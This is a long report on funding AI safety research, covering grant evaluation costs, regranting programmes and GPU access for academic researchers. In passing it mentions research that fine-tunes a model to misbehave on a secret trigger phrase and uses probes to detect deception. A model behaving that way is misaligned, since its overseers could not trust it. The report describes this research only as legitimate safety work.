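Besides costing salaries, evaluating small grants takes time that scarce grantmakers could spend on larger ones. At the same hourly rate, the $2,000 evaluation takes 20 hours, so each award takes 100. A grantmaker who can award $30 million in a 1,600-hour year could award about $1.9 million in those 100 hours. If making the $10,000 grant means those larger grants never happen, it has to do almost 190 times as much good per dollar to justify the time. The larger grants may only be delayed, which would lower that multiple, but a big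 funder with too few staff still has good reason to leave most small grants to others.

The argument for small grants is that large grants depend on them. When EA Funds launched a fund for early-stage projects in August 2026, it argued that the field had too few organisations to use the money it expected, and that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs.

AI could make the first reading of proposals cheaper. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that ranked a pool of research proposals in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it was about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the ones that had won funding. But because the test used past funding decisions as the standard, an AI that repeated the reviewers' mistakes would also have done well.

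### A committee of part-time experts

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017 until its managers decided to close it in August 2026. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000 each.

The Long-Term Future Fund put one manager in charge of each application. That manager scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 in the fund's earlier years and rose to 2.9 when money was short. Most managers spent most of their time on research or running organisations.

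From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. It accepted half of the applications it did not reject at first glance. If evaluating each of those applications cost $2,000, the fund spent $4,000 per award, or about 11% of its average grant of $37,000. A committee can therefore make fairly small grants at a reasonable cost if it quickly discards the weakest applications and accepts many of the rest.

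The Long-Term Future Fund's income was less reliable. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of it in 2022, and the fund's chair also worked there. In the summer of 2023, EA Funds announced that the chair would step down and that Open Philanthropy would match other donations two to one, up to $3.5 million, while the fund prepared to operate without Open Philanthropy's support. Monthly applications had risen from about 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. Of the grants that met its bar for funding, the fund put roughly the lowest-rated 40% on hold. One of the more promising projects it turned down needed only about $25,000 to study the alignment of a language model that plays chess.

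The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the closure. The managers had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants they were most excited about went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these took disproportionate time and created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Even a small grant can therefore require a good deal of legal work.

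The announcement also disputes that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. It puts more weight on noticing important ideas that others have overlooked, and argues that full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend too little time on the kind of work they fund. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes the opposite approach and has a full-time team. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, and it supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI.

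The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to the new fund. At the launch, the new team declined to promise response times but said it would publish figures in its quarterly reports, the first due by the end of 2026.

### Individual regrantors and one-person funds

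Manifund gives individual regrantors, many of them researchers, their own budgets instead of using a committee. The regrantors usually explain their choices in public. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, worth $2.0 million in total. About three-quarters were for roughly $10,000 or less. The largest was $200,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, made that grant after asking Forethought to apply.

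Regrantors can decide in days because they often already know the field or the applicant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, since a researcher may know of two or three excellent projects that a foundation has missed. But the researcher will eventually run out of such projects, which is a reason to keep each budget small. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise $5 million, enough to start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each.

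The Tactical Opportunities Fund depends even more on one person's contacts. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, runs it with money from several donors. Manifold (2025) described a fund with no application process, in which Zhang approached people about funding or they approached him. A newcomer he has never heard of would therefore have to know that it was worth writing to him. This arrangement suits urgent opportunities. One grant listed by Manifund was a $13,000 stipend for an American PhD student to take a temporary job in the British government's science and technology department. *Find funding fast* (2026) recommends the fund for its speed. Many of its grants are larger, though. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* shows that 46 projects have received $4.6 million through the website since 2024, an average of $100,000 each.

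### Open rounds and rapid grants

The public database grantmaking.ai opened in the summer of 2026 with a $1 million round of grants from $5,000 to $50,000. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, the reviewers were Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, who had doubted that grantmakers were scarce. Applications were mostly public, and anyone could comment. The organisers reserved $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, a cheap way to look for new grantmakers.

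A reader of the announcement worried that reviewers would be swayed by the first few comments or by famous names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately first. The organisers had considered preventing reviewers from seeing one another's scores, but decided against it for this round. They planned to make all their decisions by 28 July and, if the round went well, to give away about $1 million a month.

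BlueDot Impact started with much smaller grants. Its *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered to reimburse course participants $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 more once they had promising results. This is a good way to evaluate beginners, because a $100 experiment can reveal more about someone's research than an interview. BlueDot's first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot then began to pay for events, travel and people's time as well.

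By November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* listed 1,362 grants totaling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. By then the limit per grant was $20,000. An application takes about 15 minutes and a decision about five days. BlueDot had only about one full-time grantmaker that summer. If one person had made all the awards in a 1,600-hour year, they would have had about 70 minutes for each, including the time spent on rejections.

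BlueDot also makes larger grants to people changing careers, founders and journalists. The totals in BlueDot Impact's *Grants* add up to almost $12 million for all four programmes, about three times what it had been expected to give in 2026. So plenty of applicants met BlueDot's standard for funding, though the totals don't measure how good their projects were. Making grants quickly has other drawbacks. People who have taken BlueDot's courses or are already active in the field are more likely to receive a rapid grant, and BlueDot can't send money to India, China or 21 other countries.

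ACX Grants, run by Scott Alexander through his blog Astral Codex Ten, funds projects on topics ranging from cattle parasites to AI policy. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that he funded 42 of 654 applicants, or about 6%. If each evaluation had cost $2,000, evaluating all the applicants would have cost about $31,000 per award, more than many of the grants. One $5,000 grant went towards several thousand AI-written novels about AI behaving well, in the hope that future models would learn from them.

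With so many applications per award, Alexander could investigate only a few in depth. He said he had turned down some great ideas because he could not evaluate them thoroughly enough to feel comfortable. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, about an earlier round with 656 applications, he said he sometimes could not find anyone qualified to judge a proposal. Quick evaluation therefore most disadvantages unusual technical projects, because a generalist can learn very little about them from a brief look.

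### Waiting, reapplying and living on short grants

The table gives decision times that funders have published. Some are averages and others are only targets.

| Programme | Grant size | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days on average |
| BlueDot career transition grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks |
| BlueDot seed and media grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
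| grantmaking.ai, 2026 round | $5,000 to $50,000 | Target of 15 days after the priority deadline |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | $37,000 on average | Median of 29 days |
| Coefficient Giving career grants | Varies | Target of 6 weeks |

Such figures reveal little about the unluckiest applicants. In 2023, one person wrote that they had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without getting a reply. A manager apologised and said the fund had missed the emails. Another reader knew an applicant who had never heard that the fund was putting grants on hold.

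Long waits are especially awkward for people on short grants. If a researcher has a six-month stipend and the next decision takes two months, she has to reapply after four months, before she has finished her experiment. A five-day decision would let her finish first, but only small grants are decided that quickly. EA Funds pointed out that people who can't get an answer in time may choose a PhD or a safer job.

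Grantees may also earn less than the grant suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund often offered about 70% of what it expected a person to earn in industry. Oliver Habryka, then one of its managers, thought self-employed people generally needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If Ines could earn $100,000 in industry, a $70,000 stipend that had to cover these costs would be worth about as much as a salary of $50,000 to $58,000.

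A grant can also be too small to change anything. One volunteer with a full-time job told the organisers of grantmaking.ai that $5,000 would be no use, since only enough money to leave the job would help. The organisers suggested asking for the minimum needed to do so, say $30,000 for six months, and accepting nothing less. They added that there seemed to be more money available than great applicants, at least for the moment.

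Applicants reduce their risk of getting no grant by applying to several funders. If five funders each had an independent one-in-five chance of accepting Ines, she would have a 67% chance of at least one grant. But she would have to fill in five forms, and five evaluations at $2,000 each would cost $10,000. Sharing applications saves some of this work. With applicants' permission, the Long-Term Future Fund passed almost all of its applications to Lightcone Commons, and grantmaking.ai let people paste in what they had written for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. From May 2026, Coefficient Giving and BlueDot evaluated some career grants together for several weeks, although Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions on its own. If funders share opinions as well as applications, one evaluator's mistake can lead several of them to reject the same applicant.

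Funders also want to avoid paying twice for the same months of work. Coefficient Giving requires recipients of its *Career development and transition funding* to report other income and may change their grants as a result.

### Conflicts of interest and harmful projects

The personal knowledge that makes fast grants possible also creates conflicts of interest. Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund when it decided to send most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, the platform he had founded. The platform waived its usual fees, which would have been $140,000 on $2.8 million. A commenter approved but thought favouritism was a bigger concern than fees, because many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

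Some grantmakers have several roles at once. Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, makes speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and sits on the board of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. These roles help him hear about good projects early, but he can easily deal with the same applicant in more than one of them.

Grantmakers usually handle conflicts of interest by disclosing them. Thomas Larsen, a Manifund regrantor, attached a note about his conflict when he gave money to Lightcone Infrastructure. Alexander went further in 2025, when he wanted to support a company making lamps that kill airborne germs with far-ultraviolet light. One of its founders was a friend who had long evaluated applications for ACX Grants, so Alexander shared the cost with an outside funder. Sharing the cost offers more protection than a note if the outside funder makes its own assessment.

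The unilateralist's curse also applies to regranting, because the most optimistic evaluator can fund a project alone. Suppose three evaluators score a risky biology project +4, +1 and −1 on the Long-Term Future Fund's scale. The average is about 1.3, so the fund would reject it, but on Manifund the first evaluator could still fund it. A small budget doesn't guarantee safety, because a dangerous idea may cost little to pursue.

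Reviewers do take the risk of harm seriously. In the earlier ACX round, some feared that terrorists or dictators could use a project's results if it succeeded. Refusals on these grounds are evidence that funders look for possible harm, but they don't show how often funders miss it. Publishing proposals lets critics object, though a public description of a dangerous experiment could help someone carry it out.

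A grant can also hurt the person who receives it. One evaluator for another EA Funds programme usually turned down people who seemed unlikely to be good at the research they proposed. The evaluator was less concerned about the money than about how being paid to struggle unsuccessfully would affect them.

### Evidence on what small grants achieved

Funders require very different amounts of reporting. BlueDot asks for a short report within 60 days of the end of a rapid grant. For the larger grants described in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, it expects brief weekly updates and regular conversations, and may ask for another report later. Recipients in the grantmaking.ai round agreed to post public updates every quarter. More reporting would help funders learn, but a day spent on it uses a noticeable part of a $3,000 grant.

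Some recipients ask for privacy, which limits what outsiders can check. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that, over 11 months, 13 recipients wanted no public report of their grants, which totaled $529,819, and 25 wanted to remain anonymous.

Manifund's review of its early regrants is the most ambitious attempt to measure success, but it covers mainly the winners. Claude ranked the grants by how well they seemed to have turned out, and Manifund described the top five and the eighth. The best was a $143,000 grant in 2023 to Timaeus, a new research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. Manifund treated its grant like a stake in a startup and calculated that it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting programme's $5.2 million budget to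 date.

The calculation measures value by the size of one funder's later grant and doesn't subtract money that Timaeus might have raised elsewhere. If it were right, the failures would hardly matter, provided none of them did serious harm. Manifund was more cautious about the $335,000 its regrantors gave Apollo Research, noting that Apollo had already received $2 million from other funders.

The effect of a grant is easier to see when the recipient had a clear alternative. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long was about to look for a job when a $7,200 regrant paid for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. He founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. Bryce Cai, who received a career grant from Coefficient Giving, estimated that his move into AI safety would otherwise have taken several months longer. Both are success stories the funders chose to publish,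 so they can't show how often such grants make no difference.

Linchuan Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund published a review of his recommendation to give $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting website. He was unsure about the decision at first and later felt very good about it, but by June 2023 he was again confused about its value, although the team was doing well. Meanwhile, the collapse of FTX had made $200,000 more valuable to the field.

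Alexander has followed up his grants more systematically. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he collected reports from recipients one and three years after their grants. Many reports are missing, and people whose projects failed may be less likely to send one. Even a detailed report can leave the result unclear. One described a campaign to reform Seattle's elections, after which voters narrowly adopted the city council's rival proposal. The report's author found it hard to say whether the council's system was better than the old one, or even what to measure.

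A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested also asking rejected applicants how many had made progress without a grant. This would address the main weakness of all these reviews, their lack of a comparison group. The Long-Term Future Fund's scores could have provided a good one. Applicants who scored 2.8 were probably much like those who scored 3.0, so a large difference in what they did afterwards would suggest that the money had mattered. In 2023 the fund was planning to evaluate its grants for learning new skills, with help from outside groups.

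Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the charity evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations to donors. That judgement does not apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team and no track record yet.

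## Computing power for PhD students and academic labs

Once Ines has a stipend, she still needs graphics processors (GPUs) to run her experiments. AI companies own far more GPUs than universities do. A PhD student usually shares the university's GPUs with colleagues, who tend to want them in the same few weeks before a conference deadline.

### What safety researchers use compute for

A language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. During pre-training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting a huge collection of text. Pre-training a large model takes so much compute that safety researchers usually start with a model someone else has trained.

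Academic researchers sometimes pre-train small models. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research asked for "toy models", which are simple enough to study closely but share some important feature with large models. More often, researchers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. They might fine-tune a model to misbehave whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase, then test whether standard safety training removes the behavior.

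Researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. They can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns that tend to accompany behaviour such as deception. Other experiments only require running a model thousands of times and studying its answers, perhaps to find requests that make it break its developer's rules.

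Ines wants to monitor a model's written reasoning, so she needs only its answers and can buy them with API credits. Suppose she collects 5,000 answers of 3,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), and a second model reads every answer four times with different instructions. The first model writes 15 million tokens and the second reads 60 million. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, this costs $750. If she runs the experiment ten times as she corrects her mistakes, it costs $7,500.

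API credits would not be enough if she wanted to compare her software with a probe, because companies don't normally show customers a model's activations. She would need a model with open weights, which anyone can download, and GPUs to run it on. Research on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, has the same requirements. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, but they decide which methods customers can use and keep the resulting weights.

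*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in papers about large, general-purpose AI models. Open weights give researchers the most freedom, but the companies with the most capable models generally don't publish their weights, so a probe that works on an open model may not work on the models that most worry safety researchers.

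### How many GPUs academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and 85% had no budget for renting GPUs in the cloud. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, which may have attracted people with complaints.

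But larger surveys found similar numbers. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of 229 language-processing researchers had access to fewer than eight GPUs, even though some of them worked in industry. Just 15 respondents had about 86% of the GPUs reported. Hao and colleagues, who also surveyed 229 people, found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Everyone in their survey had finished a paper, so their figures leave out researchers who gave up on an experiment for lack of compute.

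Published papers are also a poor guide to how much compute a project needs. Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs that authors told them they had used with the number stated in their papers. In 46% of the 140 cases with both numbers, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Respondents' comments suggested that some of the extra GPUs had run experiments left out of the paper. A student who bases a budget on the experiments described in earlier papers will therefore probably ask for too little.

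Access varies greatly between institutions. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs. A Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national system with 10,000 GPUs. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 55 of 64 universities ran their own cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences did. Four institutions hold about 74% of the GPU capacity covered by *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

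Academic computers have improved, but companies' computers have improved much faster. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues collected GPU details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, median computing capacity rose almost 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, to about that of four A100s, a data-centre GPU first sold in 2020.

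*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it grows about 4,000-fold in five years. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one measures hardware speed and the other total calculation, but the difference is very large. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from a university.

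Safety researchers don't have to keep up with all of this growth. A lab studying a model's activations needs only enough GPUs to run the model, far fewer than the developer needed to train it. The gap in computing power between academic labs and developers matters most for questions about training itself, such as whether a different training method would have produced a more honest model.

### Four ways to supply compute

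A funder can give a student cash, pay for a lab's own hardware, run a shared cluster, or arrange donations of cloud time or API credits.

| Form of supply | Cost | Delay | Upkeep | Freedom of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to a student | Market price | Short, once the student has the money | The student sets up rented machines | High |
| Lab-owned hardware | Low per hour if the machines stay busy | Purchase and installation | The lab or university maintains it | High for members of the lab |
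| Shared cluster | Usually free to users | An application, then a queue | Central staff maintain it | Approved projects only |
| Donated cloud or API credits | Free to users | Depends on the donor | Low for an API, higher for rented machines | The donor's services, on its terms |

Whether a lab should own its hardware depends mainly on how busy it can keep it. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. Eight GPUs provide about 350,000 GPU-hours in five years. Let C be the total cost of owning the machine over that time and u the fraction of the time that the lab uses it. Each useful GPU-hour then costs

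C ÷ (350,000 × u)

If C is $200,000 and the machine is always busy, a GPU-hour costs about $0.57, compared with about $1.86 at Amazon's price. If the lab could rent by the hour at that price, owning would be cheaper as long as the machine was busy more than 31% of the time. Adding a part-time administrator at an assumed $50,000 a year would raise C to $450,000 and the threshold to 69%. Electricity would raise the threshold further. One administrator can look after many machines, so small labs have a good reason to share a cluster.

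Delay can matter as much as cost. The projects that Hao and colleagues asked about lasted a median of 123 days. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks and to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal. A two-month wait for compute would be about half the length of a typical project. Coefficient Giving expected to decide faster on some requests for research expenses alone, such as API credits or cloud compute.

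### What $10,000 buys

The Future of Life Institute gives PhD students cash through a fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 fellows, eight of them from 2022. The fellowship pays five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing. The institute did not accept applications in autumn 2026 because it was reconsidering the programme, and it gave no date for reopening.

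At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $10,000 buys 4,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 21 days. In late November 2026, renting an H100, the data-centre GPU that followed the A100, cost $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, $10,000 would run eight GPUs for less than 18 days. A student renting without a contract might pay more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, compared with $2.74 in completed rentals.

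| GPU and price | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $10,000 | Days on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.50 | 4,000 | 20.8 |
| H100, late November 2026 | $2.95 | 3,390 | 17.7 |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | 2,833 | 14.8 |
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | 1,050 | 5.5 |

The B200 is a newer and faster chip, so an hour on it is worth more, but not every experiment can use the extra speed.

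Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long various GPUs would take to pre-train the Pythia models, a family of small models that many researchers study. At $2.95 an hour, pre-training on H100s would cost about $2,300 for the version with 1 billion weights, $8,500 for the one with 2.8 billion, and $18,000 for the one with 6.9 billion, which is well over the limit. So the fund could pay for one moderately small model, provided that no run had to be repeated and none of the money went to conference travel. It would cover much more work if the student fine-tuned or probed existing models instead.

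These estimates assume that the student knows how to make training efficient. The 1-billion-weight model would take 41 days to train on four A100s with ordinary software settings, but 18 days with the best settings that Khandelwal and colleagues found. An hour with an experienced engineer could therefore help a student more than another thousand dollars of GPU time.

Prices are also hard to predict over a five-year PhD. The rental price of the H200, another Nvidia chip, rose by almost 15% in one week of November 2026. Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of computing power. Promising students a number of GPU-hours, instead of a fixed dollar budget, protects them from this risk.

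### Grants to university labs

BERI, which gives academics administrative help, announced an experimental Computing Grants programme on 1 December 2017 to address the shortage of computing power. The *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists several other BERI grants from the following months but no computing awards, so the experiment may have been small or brief.

Later grants paid for compute as part of building up a whole lab. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $200,000 for PhD students and compute in David Krueger's new group at Cambridge. The lab he was joining had only about two GPUs per student, scattered among many small servers and workstations, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. A student in the lab told Adam Gleave, the fund manager who investigated the grant, that the shortage limited possible experiments and wasted time.

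The fund let Krueger decide how to spend the money, so he could make quick offers to students who had deadlines from other universities. He might also have supported a student the fund would have rejected, but Gleave accepted that risk because Krueger had a strong incentive to choose well. The fund also arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any grant Krueger received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it might have paid only $80,000 in the end. Much of Gleave's case for the grant was that a new lab would train safety researchers and interest other academics in the subject. The grant is therefore better evidence of a shortage of GPUs than of how much research more GPUs would produce.

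Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160 to BERI to help Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI set up an in-house computing cluster, buy other compute and hire a part-time system administrator. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $500,000 over two years covered interns' stipends, software and compute. Funding these together helps interns, who might otherwise have a stipend but no compute for their experiments. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave the centre $48,000 to hire research engineers, whom it needed to build experiments.

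The largest of these grants went to Jacob Steinhardt's lab, also at Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes an award of $2,587,634 over three years to buy compute. At $2.95 an hour, this would pay for about 877,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 33 H100s continuously for three years. That is almost 260 times what a Buterin fellow can buy, although Steinhardt shares it with his students and other Berkeley researchers.

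A grant on this scale lets a professor plan experiments several years ahead and start the next one without applying again. The professor also decides which students get the GPUs, which saves the funder's staff a lot of work. But a student in another department, like Ines, whose supervisor was working on something else, gets nothing from it.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, opened a computing cluster in February 2023 that safety researchers at other institutions could use for free. The center said the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs. It reported that by that November about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects, which had produced 32 papers. By the end of 2024, the center counted around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year.

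The cluster has since shrunk to 80 A100s on ten Oracle cloud servers, less than a third of the earlier number, according to the centre's documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*. If the GPUs had run constantly in 2024, the larger cluster would have provided about 29,000 GPU-hours for each of that year's papers, and the smaller one about 9,000. Actual use must have been lower, because no cluster runs at full capacity all year, but a typical project may well have used more than the 3,390 GPU-hours that a Buterin fellow could rent.

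Applicants needed a suitable project and, usually, a senior position. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, a form that was closed to new applicants, said applications were primarily for professors because capacity was limited, though others could apply. Professors are easier to check, and one approval can help a whole group of students. But prioritising professors favours students whose supervisors already work on safety, who are less likely to need outside help than other students.

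Under the rules in the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Access*, researchers may use the cluster only for projects that the centre has approved. A project's leader can at first add up to four collaborators, who have the same priority in the queue. Projects have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, so researchers do not have to predict exactly how much they will use. However, one group's large experiment can make everyone else wait. The centre reviews projects three times a year, which lets it move capacity away from groups that no longer use much of it.

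### Public computers

Government computing systems are much larger than any that charities provide, and most are open to research on any subject. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review. Allen and Taufer report that it has served more than 2,000 institutions. A newer scheme, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

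Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of the national computing systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ many of the people who need large computers, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were unfair. But a researcher elsewhere may have no colleague who knows how to apply for time, and nobody to help adapt software to an unfamiliar machine.

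The American schemes are also changing. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre that will help turn the AI pilot into a permanent resource. A student starting a PhD now can't be sure which system will be available in their third year, or on what terms.

Britain offers time on its Isambard-AI supercomputer. A call that closed in July 2026 invited proposals for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours but offered no money, so applicants had to fund salaries from another source. Even the minimum was nearly 15 times what a Buterin fellow's research fund can buy. Researchers can also apply for cloud computing through *Cloud access call*, which requires them to belong to an eligible organisation and complete five sections of questions, though it encourages short answers.

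Of the 87 German university clusters in the 2026 study, nine gave access after a simple request, twelve generally required a peer-reviewed proposal, and ten served only particular research groups. Peer review makes sense for someone who wants a million GPU-hours, but for a student who needs 500, writing and reviewing the proposal could cost more than the compute, which would be about $1,500 on H100s.

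### The UK Alignment Project

The UK's Alignment Project pays for researchers as well as compute for alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. The government's AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards and put total funding at £27 million, which would average £450,000 per project if the first 60 shared all of it.

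The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 after judging each application's relevance, feasibility, originality, practical value and team. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals in detail. About 7% of all applicants received money, compared with 59% of those shortlisted. This seems a sensible use of scarce reviewers, since it saves the detailed work for proposals that are likely to succeed.

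Providing both money and compute avoids leaving a researcher with GPUs but no salary. It also lets the project support work that needs very little compute. One of the first 60 awards went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who are studying the rules and incentives that surround AI systems, and GPU-hours alone would not have helped them much. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who plan to test a more predictable way of training models at a meaningful scale and need GPUs to do it.

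### Depending on the companies under study

AI companies supply some of the compute that outsiders use to study their models. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship gives participants a monthly stipend, API credits and other compute until February 2027, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. The credits would suit Ines's experiment on written reasoning, but testing a probe on OpenAI's best model would also require internal access.

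Anthropic runs a similar programme that gives engineers and researchers funding and mentors. More than 80% of its first group produced papers, and more than 40% later joined the company full-time, according to the *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. These are impressive results for a training programme, but fellows who hope to work at Anthropic have a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody there asks them to change a paper.

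The Future of Life Institute tries to prevent this conflict of interest by placing a condition on its Buterin fellowships. The condition covers companies that the institute considers to be racing to build highly capable AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who takes a job at one of them within two years of the fellowship must donate half of all pay, including stock options and bonuses, to a charity that both sides accept. This makes such jobs less attractive, but it may also discourage good applicants who want to keep their options open. It also doesn't free fellows from relying on the same companies for API access.

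A company can also disrupt research without meaning to. If it withdraws a model halfway through a study, the researcher can't finish it and nobody else can repeat the work. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy, so a student who needs reproducible results may prefer a weaker open model to a stronger one available only through an API.

Pooled funding partly solves this problem. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. Because the institute ran the selection and outside experts reviewed the proposals, a grantee doesn't owe the award to one company. The companies could still refuse to fund later rounds if they disliked the results, so the arrangement is safest when governments and charities could replace their contributions.

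### Whether more compute leads to better research

Hao and colleagues found that researchers with more computing power tended to publish more highly cited papers. This doesn't prove that the computing power caused the citations, because a famous lab would probably attract strong students, rich funders and many citations even with ordinary computers.

Chen and colleagues used the same conference papers to try to separate some of these influences. After adjusting for factors such as a paper's year and topic, they found that a tenfold increase in GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in citation ranking, enough to move a paper from the middle of its field to just above the middle. GPU capacity was also far more concentrated than citations. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their GPUs, the 20% with the most capacity had at least 84% of the total capacity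 each year but no more than 32% of the citations.

This is good evidence that researchers can write influential papers with modest equipment, but weaker evidence of what a grant for compute would achieve. Only 39% of the 13,921 papers stated both the type and the number of GPUs, and none of the figures include experiments that researchers abandoned because they had too few GPUs. Citations are also a weak measure of safety research, since a paper that helps one company fix a dangerous fault may attract few of them.

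The Center for AI Safety's 109 papers show that researchers used the cluster, but some would have found GPUs elsewhere, and others would have studied a smaller model and still published. If a cluster has more good applicants than it can admit, a funder could learn more by choosing at random among those near the cutoff, then comparing what the admitted and rejected applicants had published two years later. A funder would lose little by doing this, because the cluster has to turn some of them away anyway.

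For now, the best sign that compute is the binding constraint is probably a specific experiment that a capable researcher has designed but can't run without more compute. A general complaint about too few GPUs is weaker evidence, since almost any researcher would accept free ones.

### Compute that could speed up AI development

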